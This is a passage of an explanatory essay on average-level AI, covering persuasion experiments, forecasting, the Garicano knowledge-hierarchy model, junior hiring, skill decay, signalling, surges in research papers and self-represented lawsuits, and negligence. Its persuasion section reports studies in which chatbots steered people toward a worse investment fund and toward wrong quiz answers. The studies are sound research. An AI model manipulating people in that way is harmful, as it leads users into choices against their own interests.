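| 56 elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | About 13 points |

The debaters had chosen the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Their coaching included practising against the AI and seeing what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The AI still outperformed them by 4.1 points, and no human persuader had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

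The AI no longer did better than the coached debaters when Hackenburg and colleagues limited its replies to close to the debaters' length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. Under the limits, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted the size of the shift very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

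This counts against the reasoning behind the prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people are slow but argue that this rarely matters outside tasks such as chess. Yet in text conversations, the AI's advantage over expert persuaders seems to have come mostly from speed, and the experts were well short of the limit.

The experiments don't directly test the narrower prediction about people acting against their own interests. People give up nothing by agreeing with a policy. In the fourth experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and AI raised 14.7 pence more per person than professional canvassers did. But people often give to charity willingly, a point Narayanan and Kapoor had already made about an earlier test with a £20 bonus.

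Two other studies come closer. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg asked people to choose between two investment funds, one of which was better in every case. When a chatbot promoted the worse fund, the share of people who chose the better one fell by almost 30 percentage points. The abstract of *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better than paid human persuaders at steering quiz takers toward both right and wrong answers. The human persuaders were ordinary online workers, so the study doesn't show that AI would beat a professional fraudster. The prediction also concerns actions with serious consequences, which researchers can't ethically test.

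Outside experiments, AI may be much less persuasive. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) estimates that AI is somewhere between the median person and the median professional at persuasion, broadly defined to include building relationships and capturing public attention. Linch gives more weight to the apparent lack of large real-world effects than to the experiments, and cites a 2025 meta-analysis of seven studies that found no significant difference in persuasiveness between people and language models. That analysis predates the models that Hackenburg and colleagues tested. The lack of visible effects could also mean that few people use AI to persuade, or that few targets will talk to it for 14 minutes.

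Lasting persuasion may be closer to a real limit, since a single conversation may have little long-term effect however good the arguments are. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The AI was still ahead, but by only 1.5 points.

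### Where more intelligence helps

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a general way to think about such differences in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Economists ask how much more a farm would produce with one more worker, given its land and tools. Amodei suggests similarly asking how much an area of work would gain from more intelligence, given its other limits, such as slow experiments, missing data, human institutions and the laws of physics. He expects very large gains in biology but little improvement in predicting chaotic systems, where tiny initial differences grow into large ones.

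Chaos makes skill less valuable because small errors grow quickly. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, it grows 1,024-fold in ten days, so measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely keeps the forecast useful for only about ten more days. Similar error growth makes weather forecasts no better than chance about 15 days ahead.

The gains from skill can differ even within one job. A brilliant solicitor may be little better than the baker at guessing whether a landlord will cancel the lease next year. But the solicitor can write a clause that protects the buyer in either case, which takes skill most people don't have.

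### Telling a limit of the task from a limit of the system

AI and experts can get the same score while both still have room to improve, because they may be making different mistakes of the same size. Suppose an event has a 70 per cent chance of happening, and a person says 80 per cent while an AI says 60. Each forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.22. Averaging them gives 70 per cent, which lowers the expected score to 0.21, the best possible. If combining tied forecasts reliably improves the score, neither forecaster had reached the limit.

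Researchers can also change one resource at a time. Slowing the AI down in the persuasion experiments showed that the debaters' limit came largely from how fast people can write. In forecasting, researchers could give a system more data or more time to reason and see whether its error falls. If it does, the system was limiting the old score. An unchanged error would be weaker evidence that the task is the limit, since the system might be unable to use the extra data or time. Simulated worlds remove some of this doubt, because researchers can set the true probabilities and calculate the best possible score exactly.

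Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* found that the best model's Brier score for forecasting world events improved from 0.117 to 0.102 in the year to October 2025, when superforecasters were still 0.017 ahead. If AI keeps improving at that rate, it should be clearly ahead of a new group of superforecasters within a year or two of catching up. If many different systems, even those without access to market prices, instead stall at the superforecasters' level while AI continues to improve at other tasks, Narayanan and Kapoor will have much better evidence that people were already near the limit of how well such events can be predicted.

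## How average-level AI would change organisations and the training of experts

If AI stops near the human average while the price of running each copy keeps falling, a firm could cheaply run as many average-level AI workers as it wanted, but it would still need people for anything harder. Economists already have a model of organisations that divide work this way, and they can use it to make fairly definite predictions about who would be in demand.

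### Routine work below, hard problems above

In a knowledge hierarchy, a model the economist Luis Garicano introduced in 2000, workers attempt every problem first and pass the ones they can't solve up to experts, who work only on those. A law firm works roughly like this when trainees draft standard contracts and take the awkward clauses to a partner.

Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, added AI to the model. Problems range in difficulty from 0 to 1, with every level equally common, and someone with knowledge *z* can solve everything up to difficulty *z*. A worker with *z* = 0.5 therefore solves half of all problems. If each problem takes a worker a day, each request for help takes a share *h* of an expert's day, whether or not the expert knows the answer. Since *n* workers make *n*(1 − *z*) requests a day, one expert can support

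*n* = 1 / (*h*(1 − *z*))

The table below assumes that a request takes a fifth of a day (*h* = 0.2) and that the expert can solve everything.

| Share of problems AI solves | AI workers per expert | Solved by AI alone each day | Added by the expert each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 90% | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| 98% | 250 | 245 | 5 |

Better AI lets each expert support far more workers, but expert time still limits how many hard problems a firm can solve. If an expert can solve five a day, a firm that needs ten solved each day must employ two experts, however cheap its AI is, unless many copies of the AI can together solve problems that one copy can't.

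The formula assumes that AI asks for help whenever it needs to. If it guesses instead, the expert has to check all its work. If each check takes as long as a request for help, one expert can support only five AI workers, even if those workers are right 90 per cent of the time. Today's leading models differ greatly in how often they guess, so two systems of equal ability could be worth very different amounts to a firm.

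The model also puts all knowledge on one scale, so an expert can do everything the AI can. *The Turing Valley* (2024) considers people and machines whose skills differ in kind. Suppose an expert can solve 80 of 100 problems, and an AI can solve 50 and passes the rest to the expert. If the expert can also solve all of the AI's 50, they can solve only 30 of the 50 they receive, or 60%, compared with 80% of the full set. But if the AI's 50 include the 20 that the expert can't solve, the expert can solve every problem they receive. An AI with unusual strengths may therefore be a better partner than one that resembles an average employee.

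### Who gains and who loses pay

Ide and Talamàs call an AI "basic" if it knows as much as the people who would do routine work if there were no AI, and "advanced" if it knows as much as the experts who would help them. Average-level AI is basic in their main case, because each expert supports more than one worker, so the median person is a worker.

When basic AI can work on its own, the most knowledgeable experts move to supervising machines. The remaining human workers have to ask less knowledgeable people for help, including some former workers who have moved up. The most knowledgeable people always gain, while anyone who knows exactly as much as the AI always loses, because firms can use the AI instead. The least knowledgeable gain only if the AI is good enough.

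To see how large these effects can be, suppose every level of knowledge is equally common and *h* is again 0.2. The model then gives the following pay, in solved problems per day.

| Place in the order of knowledge | Pay before AI | Pay with AI at the median |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Median | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 90th percentile | 0.96 | 4.00 |
| Top | 1.86 | 5.00 |

Average pay rises by about 70 per cent, but everyone below roughly the 58th percentile earns less. The share of people who handle hard problems grows from 10 to 47 per cent. In practice, many of them would need years of training first.

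Nobody is unemployed in this example, because the model assumes there is more work than people and machines together can do. Ide and Talamàs also consider the case where there is more computing power than the available work requires. Everyone less knowledgeable than the AI then loses their job, which means half of the people in the model if the AI is at the median. Falling computing prices make this case more relevant. However, the model covers only knowledge work, so some of the people who lose their jobs might find manual ones.

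If AI can only give advice, however, the least knowledgeable workers benefit most, provided the advice is good enough, although total output is lower than with AI that works independently. In the example above, even the least knowledgeable worker earns 0.71 with human help, while a median AI adviser could raise that worker's output only to 0.50, so nobody would use it. This assumes workers can ask for help only once. If they could try the AI first at no cost and then ask a person, even an average adviser would be useful.

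### What early AI assistants did at work

Experiments from 2023 to 2025 used much weaker models than today's. They are weak evidence about the best current AI, but they are valuable as the closest observations anyone has of roughly average-level AI at work.

In the best known of these studies, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond examined customer-support staff who received AI suggestions during conversations. Ide and Talamàs report that less skilled staff became significantly more productive, while the productivity of experienced staff hardly changed. Gao (2025), in *Artificial or Human Intelligence*, adds that the most skilled staff finished conversations slightly faster but resolved a smaller share of problems. Noy and Zhang also found, in an experiment on writing tasks, that AI helped weaker workers more than stronger ones.

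An assistant at the human average should have this effect, since it can most help people below its own level. But Gao notes that such tools learn from highly skilled workers. The support assistant may have been passing on the best employees' methods, which would make it better than average at that job.

These experiments all tested AI as an adviser, so they don't show what happens when it does the work itself. Ide and Talamàs cite a study of job advertisements that found fewer openings for entry-level office work and more for executives after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. This fits their prediction for basic AI that works independently.

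Start-ups built around AI show a similar pattern. Kim and Koning compared nearly 2,900 start-ups backed by Y Combinator with other young American companies, according to Financial Express' *A brutal 11% plunge*. Entry-level employees made up 19 per cent of staff at the AI start-ups and 30 per cent at the others. Adjusting for differences in industry and age reduced the gap to about four percentage points. The AI start-ups also had fewer layers of management.

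### So-so automation

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo use the term "so-so automation" for technology that is just good enough to replace workers but does little to raise output. Suppose a call costs a firm £2 when a person answers it and £1.90 when an AI does, with equally good results. Switching saves the firm 10p a call, and the employee loses the work. A saving that small barely lowers prices, so it creates little new demand and few new jobs elsewhere.

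If the AI's price falls to 2p a call, the firm saves £1.98 per call. It may then charge customers less or offer services that were too expensive before. Average-level AI would therefore not stay so-so on tasks it could do completely.

Average-level AI could remain "so-so", meaning that it raises productivity only a little, on work that also needs an expert. If expert time makes up 70 per cent of a project's cost, even free AI for the rest can cut the total by at most 30 per cent. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, suggests that current AI may be so-so in this sense, because it saves experts little time or because people can supervise only a limited amount of work at once.

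### How juniors pay for their training

If experts are the bottleneck, firms should want more of them. But people usually become experts by doing the junior work that average-level AI would take over.

The damage from training fewer people would appear late. Suppose a profession has 3,000 experts, who train for ten years and then practise for 30, so 100 qualify and 100 retire each year. If the intake halves today, the number of experts stays the same for ten years, then falls by 50 a year until it reaches 1,500. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* argues that today's productivity gains depend largely on people who developed their judgement before AI existed.

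Firms hesitate to pay for general training because a rival can hire the trainee afterwards. Juniors cover the cost by doing profitable work while they learn. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* gives the example of a law firm that charges clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer to review contracts. If AI can review them for a few dollars, that work no longer covers the cost of the junior's training.

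In *Training in the Age of AI*, Luis Garicano and Luis Rayo work out when this bargain survives. They consider the ratio of a fully trained expert's output to that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above *e* (about 2.72), training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as before AI.

A simplified version shows where *e* comes from. Suppose a trainee works unpaid for *T* years and then earns an expert's full output, *M*, every year. The trainee could leave earlier and earn whatever their current knowledge allows. If people discount future income at a rate *r*, the firm can keep the trainee only by teaching slowly enough that output at time *t* is no more than

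*X*(*t*) = *M* e^(−*r*(*T* − *t*))

The work is then worth *M* *T* e^(−*rT*) to the firm in today's money. This value is highest when *T* = 1/*r*. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, training lasts ten years, and the trainee starts at *M*/*e*, about 37 per cent of an expert's output.

If AI can already do more than that, the trainee has to start at a higher level and the firm has less left to teach. When an expert produces twice as much as a novice who just beats AI, training lasts about seven years and the firm's return falls by 6 per cent. When the expert produces only 1.2 times as much, training lasts less than two years and the return falls by almost 60 per cent. The cost of taking on a trainee might then outweigh the benefit.

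A ceiling near the human average would protect training in fields where experts are far above average, such as surgery or complicated contracts, but less so in fields where they are only slightly better than the median adult. AI can also make experts more productive, which increases their advantage over the average. Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species* (2026) describes the outcome as a race between this effect and the loss of junior work. If AI stopped improving, the loss of junior work would eventually stop growing, while experts could keep finding better ways to use AI.

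Ide's model shows that the quality of training can fall even if no junior jobs disappear. Juniors in the model learn as much as the expert they work with knows. Suppose a leading surgeon who used to train ten juniors now needs only four, and the other six go to a mediocre hospital. The next generation will have four surgeons of the highest standard instead of ten. The six might pay to train with the leading surgeon, but they have no savings and can't borrow against skills they don't yet have. The result reverses if AI saves the leading surgeon enough time to run several teams and train more juniors in total.

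### The evidence on junior hiring

American payroll records show the kind of drop in junior employment that these models predict. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the rest. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, calculate that young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the rest (1 − 0.89/1.10). They found no comparable gap for experienced workers and no sign of widespread job losses.

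The gap came mainly from reduced hiring, not dismissals. It was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do a task for them. Young people's employment didn't fall in the same way in occupations where AI mostly assists people with their own work.

Higher interest rates and remote work could also have contributed to the decline in entry-level jobs. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and remote work makes it harder to train beginners. In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) ask whether AI is responsible at all. Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026) reports that the two Google economists place the turning point in AI-exposed jobs months before ChatGPT's release. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several explanations by comparing the most and least exposed fifths of occupations.

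| Differences between occupations that the comparison allows for | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points |
| Remote work | 15.2 points |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9.1 points |
| All three | 8.0 points, not statistically significant |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, at least by this measure, but education explains about half. The education result is hard to interpret because AI is good at much of what universities teach, so controlling for education may also remove part of AI's effect.

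The gap is also much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, it was 13.2 points in the payroll records but only 2.2 in a large government survey, where it wasn't statistically significant. The payroll sample contains too many large firms and too many jobs exposed to AI to represent the whole country.

Other figures suggest a broader slump in hiring. Economic Innovation Group's *Smells Like Teen Unemployment* reports that unemployment rose by 4 points among teenagers and by only 1.5 points among recent graduates, although few teenagers do office work that AI could take over. In Sweden, interest rates began to rise seven months before ChatGPT's release, which helps researchers separate the effects of higher rates from those of AI. A summary of their work in ProMarket attributes the overall fall in job openings to monetary policy, but says that AI is changing who gets hired.

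AI has probably reduced junior hiring in some occupations, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. The figures also cover years in which AI improved from roughly average human ability to well above it on many tasks. If AI had stopped improving in 2023, the gap might have stopped growing sooner.

### Students just above and below AI's level

Even if firms kept hiring juniors, cheap AI could change how much people choose to learn. Gao models a student who wants to solve as many problems as possible with AI's help, but weighs this against the effort of studying. The AI solves problems up to difficulty *d* with probability *p* and cannot solve harder ones.

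For a student below the AI's level, learning a little more helps only when the AI makes a mistake, so the benefit is 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability that the AI is right. Above that level, the AI can't help, so the benefit of learning a little more is 1. Students therefore tend to stop well short of the AI's level or go well past it.

For example, suppose the AI solves the easier half of all problems 90 per cent of the time, and reaching ability *a* takes *a*²/(2*t*) units of effort, where quicker learners have a higher *t*. Without AI, students with *t* of 0.90 and 0.92 would reach abilities of 0.90 and 0.92. With AI, the second still reaches 0.92, but the first, who would have far surpassed the AI, stops at 0.09. That student now solves about 46 per cent of problems with the AI's help, down from 90 per cent without it, but is slightly better off because they spend so much less effort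 studying.

The gap is this extreme partly because every problem in the example has the same value. If hard problems were worth much more, as they are in the knowledge hierarchy, more students would study past the AI's level. Gao also shows that AI can raise ability if it makes advanced material easier to learn.

A study by Bastani and colleagues in high-school mathematics classes, described by Gao, supports the idea that easy answers reduce learning. Students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did 48 per cent better on practice problems than those without it, but 17 per cent worse on a later exam without AI. GPT-4 got about half of the problems wrong, and students often copied its mistakes. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores by 127 per cent and had no significant effect on exam results. The hint version had been given the correct solutions, so the two versions'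 practice scores aren't directly comparable.

### A simulated collapse of human skill

People can also lose skills they already have. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) cites a study in which experienced doctors used AI for 12 weeks to look for growths in the bowel. When they then worked without it, their detection rate was 21 per cent lower than before.

Park and colleagues built a model of this process for a whole society. Human skill, *H*, and the share of work people hand to AI, *D*, both range from 0 to 1 and change over time as follows:

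d*H*/d*t* = α(*H* + ε)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − β*HD*

d*D*/d*t* = γ(*K* − *H*)(1 − *D*)*D* + δ*D*(1 − *D*)*D̄*

In the first equation, people learn through practice at rate α and forget through disuse at rate β. The small constant ε allows some learning even when people start from almost nothing. In the second, people hand over more work to AI when its ability, *K*, exceeds their own, and when others hand over more (*D̄* is the average share handed over). The constants γ and δ set the strength of those two effects.

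In simulations with 100 people, skill collapsed over a narrow range of AI ability.

| AI ability (*K*) | Human skill that remains (*H*) |
|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | Above 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.59 |
| 0.90 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 |

Park and colleagues measure *K* as the AI's score divided by an expert's. Average-level AI would probably fall below the danger zone in contract drafting, where the median adult is far worse than an expert. It could be inside the zone for everyday skills such as writing a clear letter, where most adults are close to the best. This matters for experts too, because many build advanced skills on simple ones.

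The threshold comes from the equations and has never been observed. Park and colleagues acknowledge this and call the threshold a hypothesis. For instance, they set the forgetting rate for bowel examinations from the single 21 per cent figure, so the model's match with that figure can't test the model. In the main simulations, newcomers start with the population's average skill, which assumes that schools can't make up for any of a decline. The equations also make complete dependence stable even when *K* is zero, because social pressure alone keeps people using an AI that can't do anything.

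Regular practice without AI slows the decline. At *K* = 0.90, doing a fifth of all tasks unaided raises the remaining skill from 0.16 to 0.31, and doing two-fifths raises it to 0.53. Park and colleagues describe the smaller gain as preserving 92 per cent more skill, but more than two-thirds would still be gone. For the same reason, American aviation regulators already recommend that airline pilots spend more time flying by hand.

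An organisation would also have to choose which tasks to keep for practice. Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For*, suggests asking whether an exercise only produced something useful or also taught judgement. A law firm could let AI format contracts but still have trainees review some unaided, so that they learn to notice missing clauses.

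## How average-level AI would change selection, certification and legal standards

Law firms choose trainees by reading application letters, which are useful only because a good one is hard to write. Other institutions rely on similar evidence. A decent essay suggests that a student understood the course, and a well-drafted legal claim suggests that somebody thought it worth paying a lawyer. Average-level AI would let people produce decent work with almost no effort or expense, while excellent work would stay as hard to produce as before.

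### What a good letter shows

Economists call such evidence a signal. It works when able people find it easier to produce than others do. Suppose half of all applicants are able, and that able applicants write a good letter 80 per cent of the time and others 30 per cent. The chance that the writer of a good letter is able is then

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 73%

If AI raises the two rates to 95 and 90 per cent, the chance falls to 51 per cent, barely better than picking an applicant at random. A bad letter still counts against its writer, but only 7.5 per cent of applicants now send one, so rejecting those applicants hardly shortens the list.

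Now suppose that 20 per cent of able applicants and 2 per cent of the others can write an excellent letter, and that AI can't. An applicant who writes one still has a 91 per cent chance of being able. The firm could interview only those applicants, but it would then miss four out of five able people. If AI plateaued below that level, it would therefore weaken the signals that separate competent people from the rest, but not those that pick out a few outstanding people.

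In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) looked for this effect on Freelancer.com, where employers post small coding jobs and freelancers apply with a short proposal and a price. They used a language model to score how well each proposal fitted the job, and click records to measure how long the freelancer had spent on it. Before AI writing tools spread, tailoring a proposal one standard deviation better improved a freelancer's chance of being hired as much as cutting the bid by $26, when bids ranged from $30 to $250. Tailoring reflected effort, and effort predicted whether the freelancer would finish the job. After the tools spread, employers gave tailoring much less weight, and it no longer predicted whether the job would be finished. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones tended to have taken less effort.

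Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which proposals revealed nothing about ability. Employers hired freelancers from the top fifth of ability 19 per cent less often and those from the bottom fifth 14 per cent more often. Employers lost almost nothing, because freelancers competed on price instead and wages fell by 5 per cent. Abler freelancers did worse partly because they tend to charge more. The simulation removed the signal completely, so the real effect may be smaller. Employers who can interview applicants also have more information than those on Freelancer.com, where reputation and other visible facts explained only about 3 per cent of the differences in ability.

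### A flood of research papers

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied 2.1 million preprints, papers that researchers post online before peer review. They counted an author as having adopted AI from the first abstract that statistically resembled machine-written text, then compared adopters with similar authors who hadn't. Adopters' output rose by 36 per cent on arXiv, the largest preprint server, and by 53 and 60 per cent on two others. The data end in June 2024, so the models adopters used were much closer to average human ability than today's best.

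Writing quality also became a misleading guide. Among papers written without AI, those with more complex prose were more likely to reach a journal or conference, but among AI-assisted papers they were less likely to. Kusumegi and colleagues found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to an AI conference. They warn that editors who can no longer judge papers by their writing may rely more on an author's reputation and university.

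The journal *Organization Science* received 42 per cent more submissions after ChatGPT's release. *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) compared the abstracts' scores from AI-detection software with the editors' decisions. The last column below shows the number of papers per invitation to revise.

| AI score of the abstract | Papers | Rejected without review | Papers per invitation to revise |
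|---|---|---|---|
| Below 15% | 2,754 | 44% | 8 |
| 15–30% | 771 | 39% | 8 |
| 30–70% | 717 | 57% | 18 |
| Above 70% | 473 | 70% | 32 |

Editors could still recognise weak papers, but in the most AI-heavy group they had to read about four times as many papers to find a promising one. This may reflect who relies on AI most rather than AI making papers worse, because AI use no longer significantly predicted the editorial decision when Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same author. The number of submissions with high AI scores also grew faster at business schools that had responded strongly to an earlier ranking based on publication counts.

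AI can make screening harder even when it improves a paper. In the editors' panel discussion *Generative AI in Publishing* (2026), one editor said that conscientious authors were using AI to polish their presentation, which made their papers harder to reject at first reading. The panel's observations didn't show a consistent effect on quality.

On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explains that before AI there was a practical limit to how fast anyone could write papers, and calls the cap a stopgap. Monthly submissions had risen from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and that month's submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Submissions rose again in October, to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite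 author cap* (2026). Under the cap, 21,076 people submitting two papers each could produce that total.

In *The Verification Bottleneck*, Achim (2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that the main danger is a loss of information. If editors could see quality directly, making research easier to produce would never reduce how much knowledge reviewers verify. But editors in the model see only a paper's scope, which is roughly how ambitious it is. As weak researchers find it easier to imitate ambitious work, editors have to demand more scope to tell researchers apart, and broader papers take longer to check. Beyond some point, verified knowledge stops growing and may fall. Reviewers then volunteer less time because each hour achieves less, which makes the problem worse. Society could still gain overall because research takes fewer resources to produce.

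By making writing easier, AI also removes a disadvantage that has little to do with scientific ability, the difficulty of writing in a foreign language. In the preprint study, output rose by 43 to 89 per cent among AI adopters with Asian names at Asian institutions, compared with 24 to 46 per cent among those with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. *Large language models reshape the language of science* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) likewise concludes from 21 million abstracts that AI may help authors who work in other languages to publish in English. So far, AI has not clearly helped these authors get past editors. At *Organization Science*, using it didn't improve the chances that teams from non-English-speaking countries would pass the first screening.

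### Lawsuits without lawyers

Courts face a similar increase in cases filed by people without lawyers. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, analysed about 2.8 million American federal civil cases filed between 2008 and 2025. Plaintiffs had no lawyer in 11.3 per cent of cases before ChatGPT's release and 16.9 per cent after it, reaching 22.3 per cent in the last quarter of the data. On average, people without lawyers filed 2,271 more cases per quarter after the release, while lawyers filed 1,017 fewer. People who would otherwise have hired a lawyer could therefore explain less than half of the increase.

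Cohen-Sasson also looked for signs of AI writing, such as sentences of unusually even length, in complaints from two groups of cases where self-representation had grown quickly. Among complaints written without a standard form, the share with strong signs of AI was about 14 percentage points higher than before ChatGPT.

| Complaints since ChatGPT, written without a form | Strong signs of AI | Others |
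|---|---|---|
| Legal citations per 1,000 words (median) | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| Plaintiff's first appearance in the sample | 79% | 70% |
| Dismissed, among finished cases | 61% | 54% |
| Won by the plaintiff, among cases with a clear judgment | 6.4% | 8.4% (difference not significant) |

The complaints that looked more professional did worse. AI may have added citations without strengthening the case, or it may have encouraged people to file weaker cases. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, and many recent cases are still open. It also can't show that AI caused the overall rise in self-representation, although the share had been almost flat until late 2022.

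Even a plaintiff who loses has had a chance to be heard, and if the success rate stays the same while filings rise, more people win. Cohen-Sasson calls this gain "access to drafting", as distinct from access to a legal remedy. The gain has not gone mainly to the poorest plaintiffs, since the share of self-represented plaintiffs who received a fee waiver fell from 42 to 36 per cent.

Such help could matter in British employment tribunals. Thomson Reuters reports that claimants without lawyers win 44 per cent of the cases that reach a hearing, compared with 52 per cent for those with lawyers. Many claimants without lawyers never reach a hearing, and in an analysis of more than 2,700 dismissed claims, most had failed because the claimant stopped responding. Average-level AI could draft replies and track deadlines.

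More claims also mean longer waits for everyone. Linklaters says tribunal guidance partly attributes the rise in claims to AI. But Irwin Mitchell's *Employment Tribunals in crisis* (2026) attributes the backlog of over 65,000 cases to reduced capacity, noting that tribunals once handled many more cases at a similar pace.

### Examinations and professional licences

Universities have the same problem with essays that students write at home. Suppose a course has one such essay and one supervised exam, and on each, able students do well 80 per cent of the time and other students 30 per cent. If half of the students are able and the two results are independent, a student who does well on both has an 88 per cent chance of being able. If AI raises the rates for the essay to 95 and 90 per cent, that chance falls to 74 per cent, only one point more than the exam provides alone. A second supervised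 exam would restore the 88 per cent.

Coursework marks can rise while students learn less, as practice scores did in the school experiment with GPT-4 that Gao describes. Some universities have moved marks from home essays to supervised or oral exams. This helps ensure that grades reflect students' own work, but long projects, which show whether a student can plan and revise, then count for less.

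Examiners for a professional licence have to decide whether candidates may use AI during the test. A solicitor who always has AI at work may never need to write a standard contract unaided, but does need to notice when the AI has left out a clause about the landlord. An exam could test this by giving candidates an AI draft with serious gaps and setting the pass mark above what the AI scores alone. Average-level AI would leave a wide range of possible pass marks above its own score in law or medicine, but a narrow one in a test of everyday letter writing.

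### Fees, caps and other remedies

Institutions can discourage weak submissions by charging for them or limiting their number. Lawford (2026), in *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap*, works out when each is better. Suppose each author has ten possible papers, with quality spread evenly from 0 to 1, and reviewers can handle an average of two per author. Lawford's formulas then give the following results.

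| Rule | Average quality of reviewed papers | Authors who submit at least one |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.50 | All |
| Two papers per author | 0.86 | All |
| A fee that is equally hard for everyone to pay | 0.90 | About 89% |
| A fee that is twice as hard to pay for half of the authors | 0.80 | About half |

With the first kind of fee, everyone submits only papers with a quality of at least 0.8, and an author who has four such papers can submit all four. A cap of two papers would force that author to hold two back, while someone with no good papers could still submit two weak ones. But when the fee is harder for some authors to pay, a fee high enough to keep the workload down excludes them completely, and the others submit anything above 0.6.

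A cap works only if authors know which of their papers are best. Lawford cites evidence that they do, although they are overconfident. At one computer science conference, authors' rankings of their own papers predicted later citations better than reviewers' scores did. At another, the median author predicted a 70 per cent chance of acceptance when the real rate was about 25 per cent.

Journals are trying both submission caps and fees. *The Accounting Review* limits each author to eight new submissions in two years, while *California Management Review* introduced fees in September 2026 because its caps had not been enough. Achim suggests basing fees on a paper's scope, so that imitating ambitious work costs more. Court fees are harder to justify because they could exclude the people who can now file a claim because of AI.

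Submission caps also have weaknesses. The blogger telescoper (2026) points out that co-authors can take turns submitting, since arXiv counts a paper only against the person who uploads it. Avasthi (2026) objects that the amount of new science on the site now depends on how much moderators can read. A cap holds back a productive scientist with three good papers as much as someone with three bad ones. One argument for a cap is that a fairly small share of authors sends many poor papers and takes up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time, according to Thomas Dietterich, the head of arXiv's editorial advisory council (quoted in The Insider, 2026).

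Penalties target carelessness more directly. According to CERN Courier (2026), arXiv may suspend authors for a year if a paper contains clear evidence of unchecked AI output, such as references to papers that don't exist. This gives authors a reason to check their work, but it won't keep out a weak paper with real references.

Oral exams test whether people understand work they have submitted, but they take a lot of staff time. A 20-minute interview with each of 200 students takes 67 hours. Interviewing a random tenth takes less than seven, and may deter the rest if failing to explain an essay carries a serious penalty. Interviews can also bring back the disadvantage that AI removed for people less fluent in the examiner's language. Supervised written exams cost less per person and are easier to mark consistently. Neither method suits a scientific paper, whose value depends more on whether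 the result is true and important than on whether the author can explain it unaided.

AI screening is the only one of these remedies that gets easier to provide as submissions get easier to produce. Kusumegi and colleagues suggest AI reviewers that check claims and look for inconsistent methods. Average-level AI could check whether references exist. But if it couldn't tell a sound argument from one that only looked sound, its approval would mean as little as a good letter does now, and its mistakes could recur at every journal that used it.

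Reviewers have also started using AI. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) cites a report that AI had generated 21 per cent of the reviews for a major AI conference. At *Organization Science*, AI-generated reviews focused more on theory and less on data than human reviews did.

### Reasonable care

Some legal rules are based on the conduct or ability of an imagined person, so cheap AI could change what the law requires even if no statute changes. In negligence cases, courts ask whether the defendant took as much care as a reasonable person would have, and whether a lack of care caused the harm. The reasonable person isn't the median person, so reading messages at the wheel is negligent even if most drivers sometimes do it. Professionals have to meet the standard of a competent member of their profession, so average-level AI would usually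 fall short of what a client may expect from a solicitor. A solicitor who passed on an AI's draft unchecked would have no excuse if it left out a necessary clause.

AI could still raise the standard by making precautions cheaper. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed that leaving out a precaution is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the chance of harm without it and *L* is the size of the loss. Not every court uses the formula, but it shows the effect clearly. Suppose one in 10,000 of a bakery's cakes has a label that leaves out an allergen, and each such mistake causes a loss of £10,000 on average. The expected loss is £1 per cake. If a person needs £3 worth of time to check a label properly, the formula doesn't require the check. If AI can do it for 2p and catches half of the mistakes, the check prevents an expected loss of 50p, so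 leaving it out becomes negligent. The AI doesn't need to be better than a person for this to happen.

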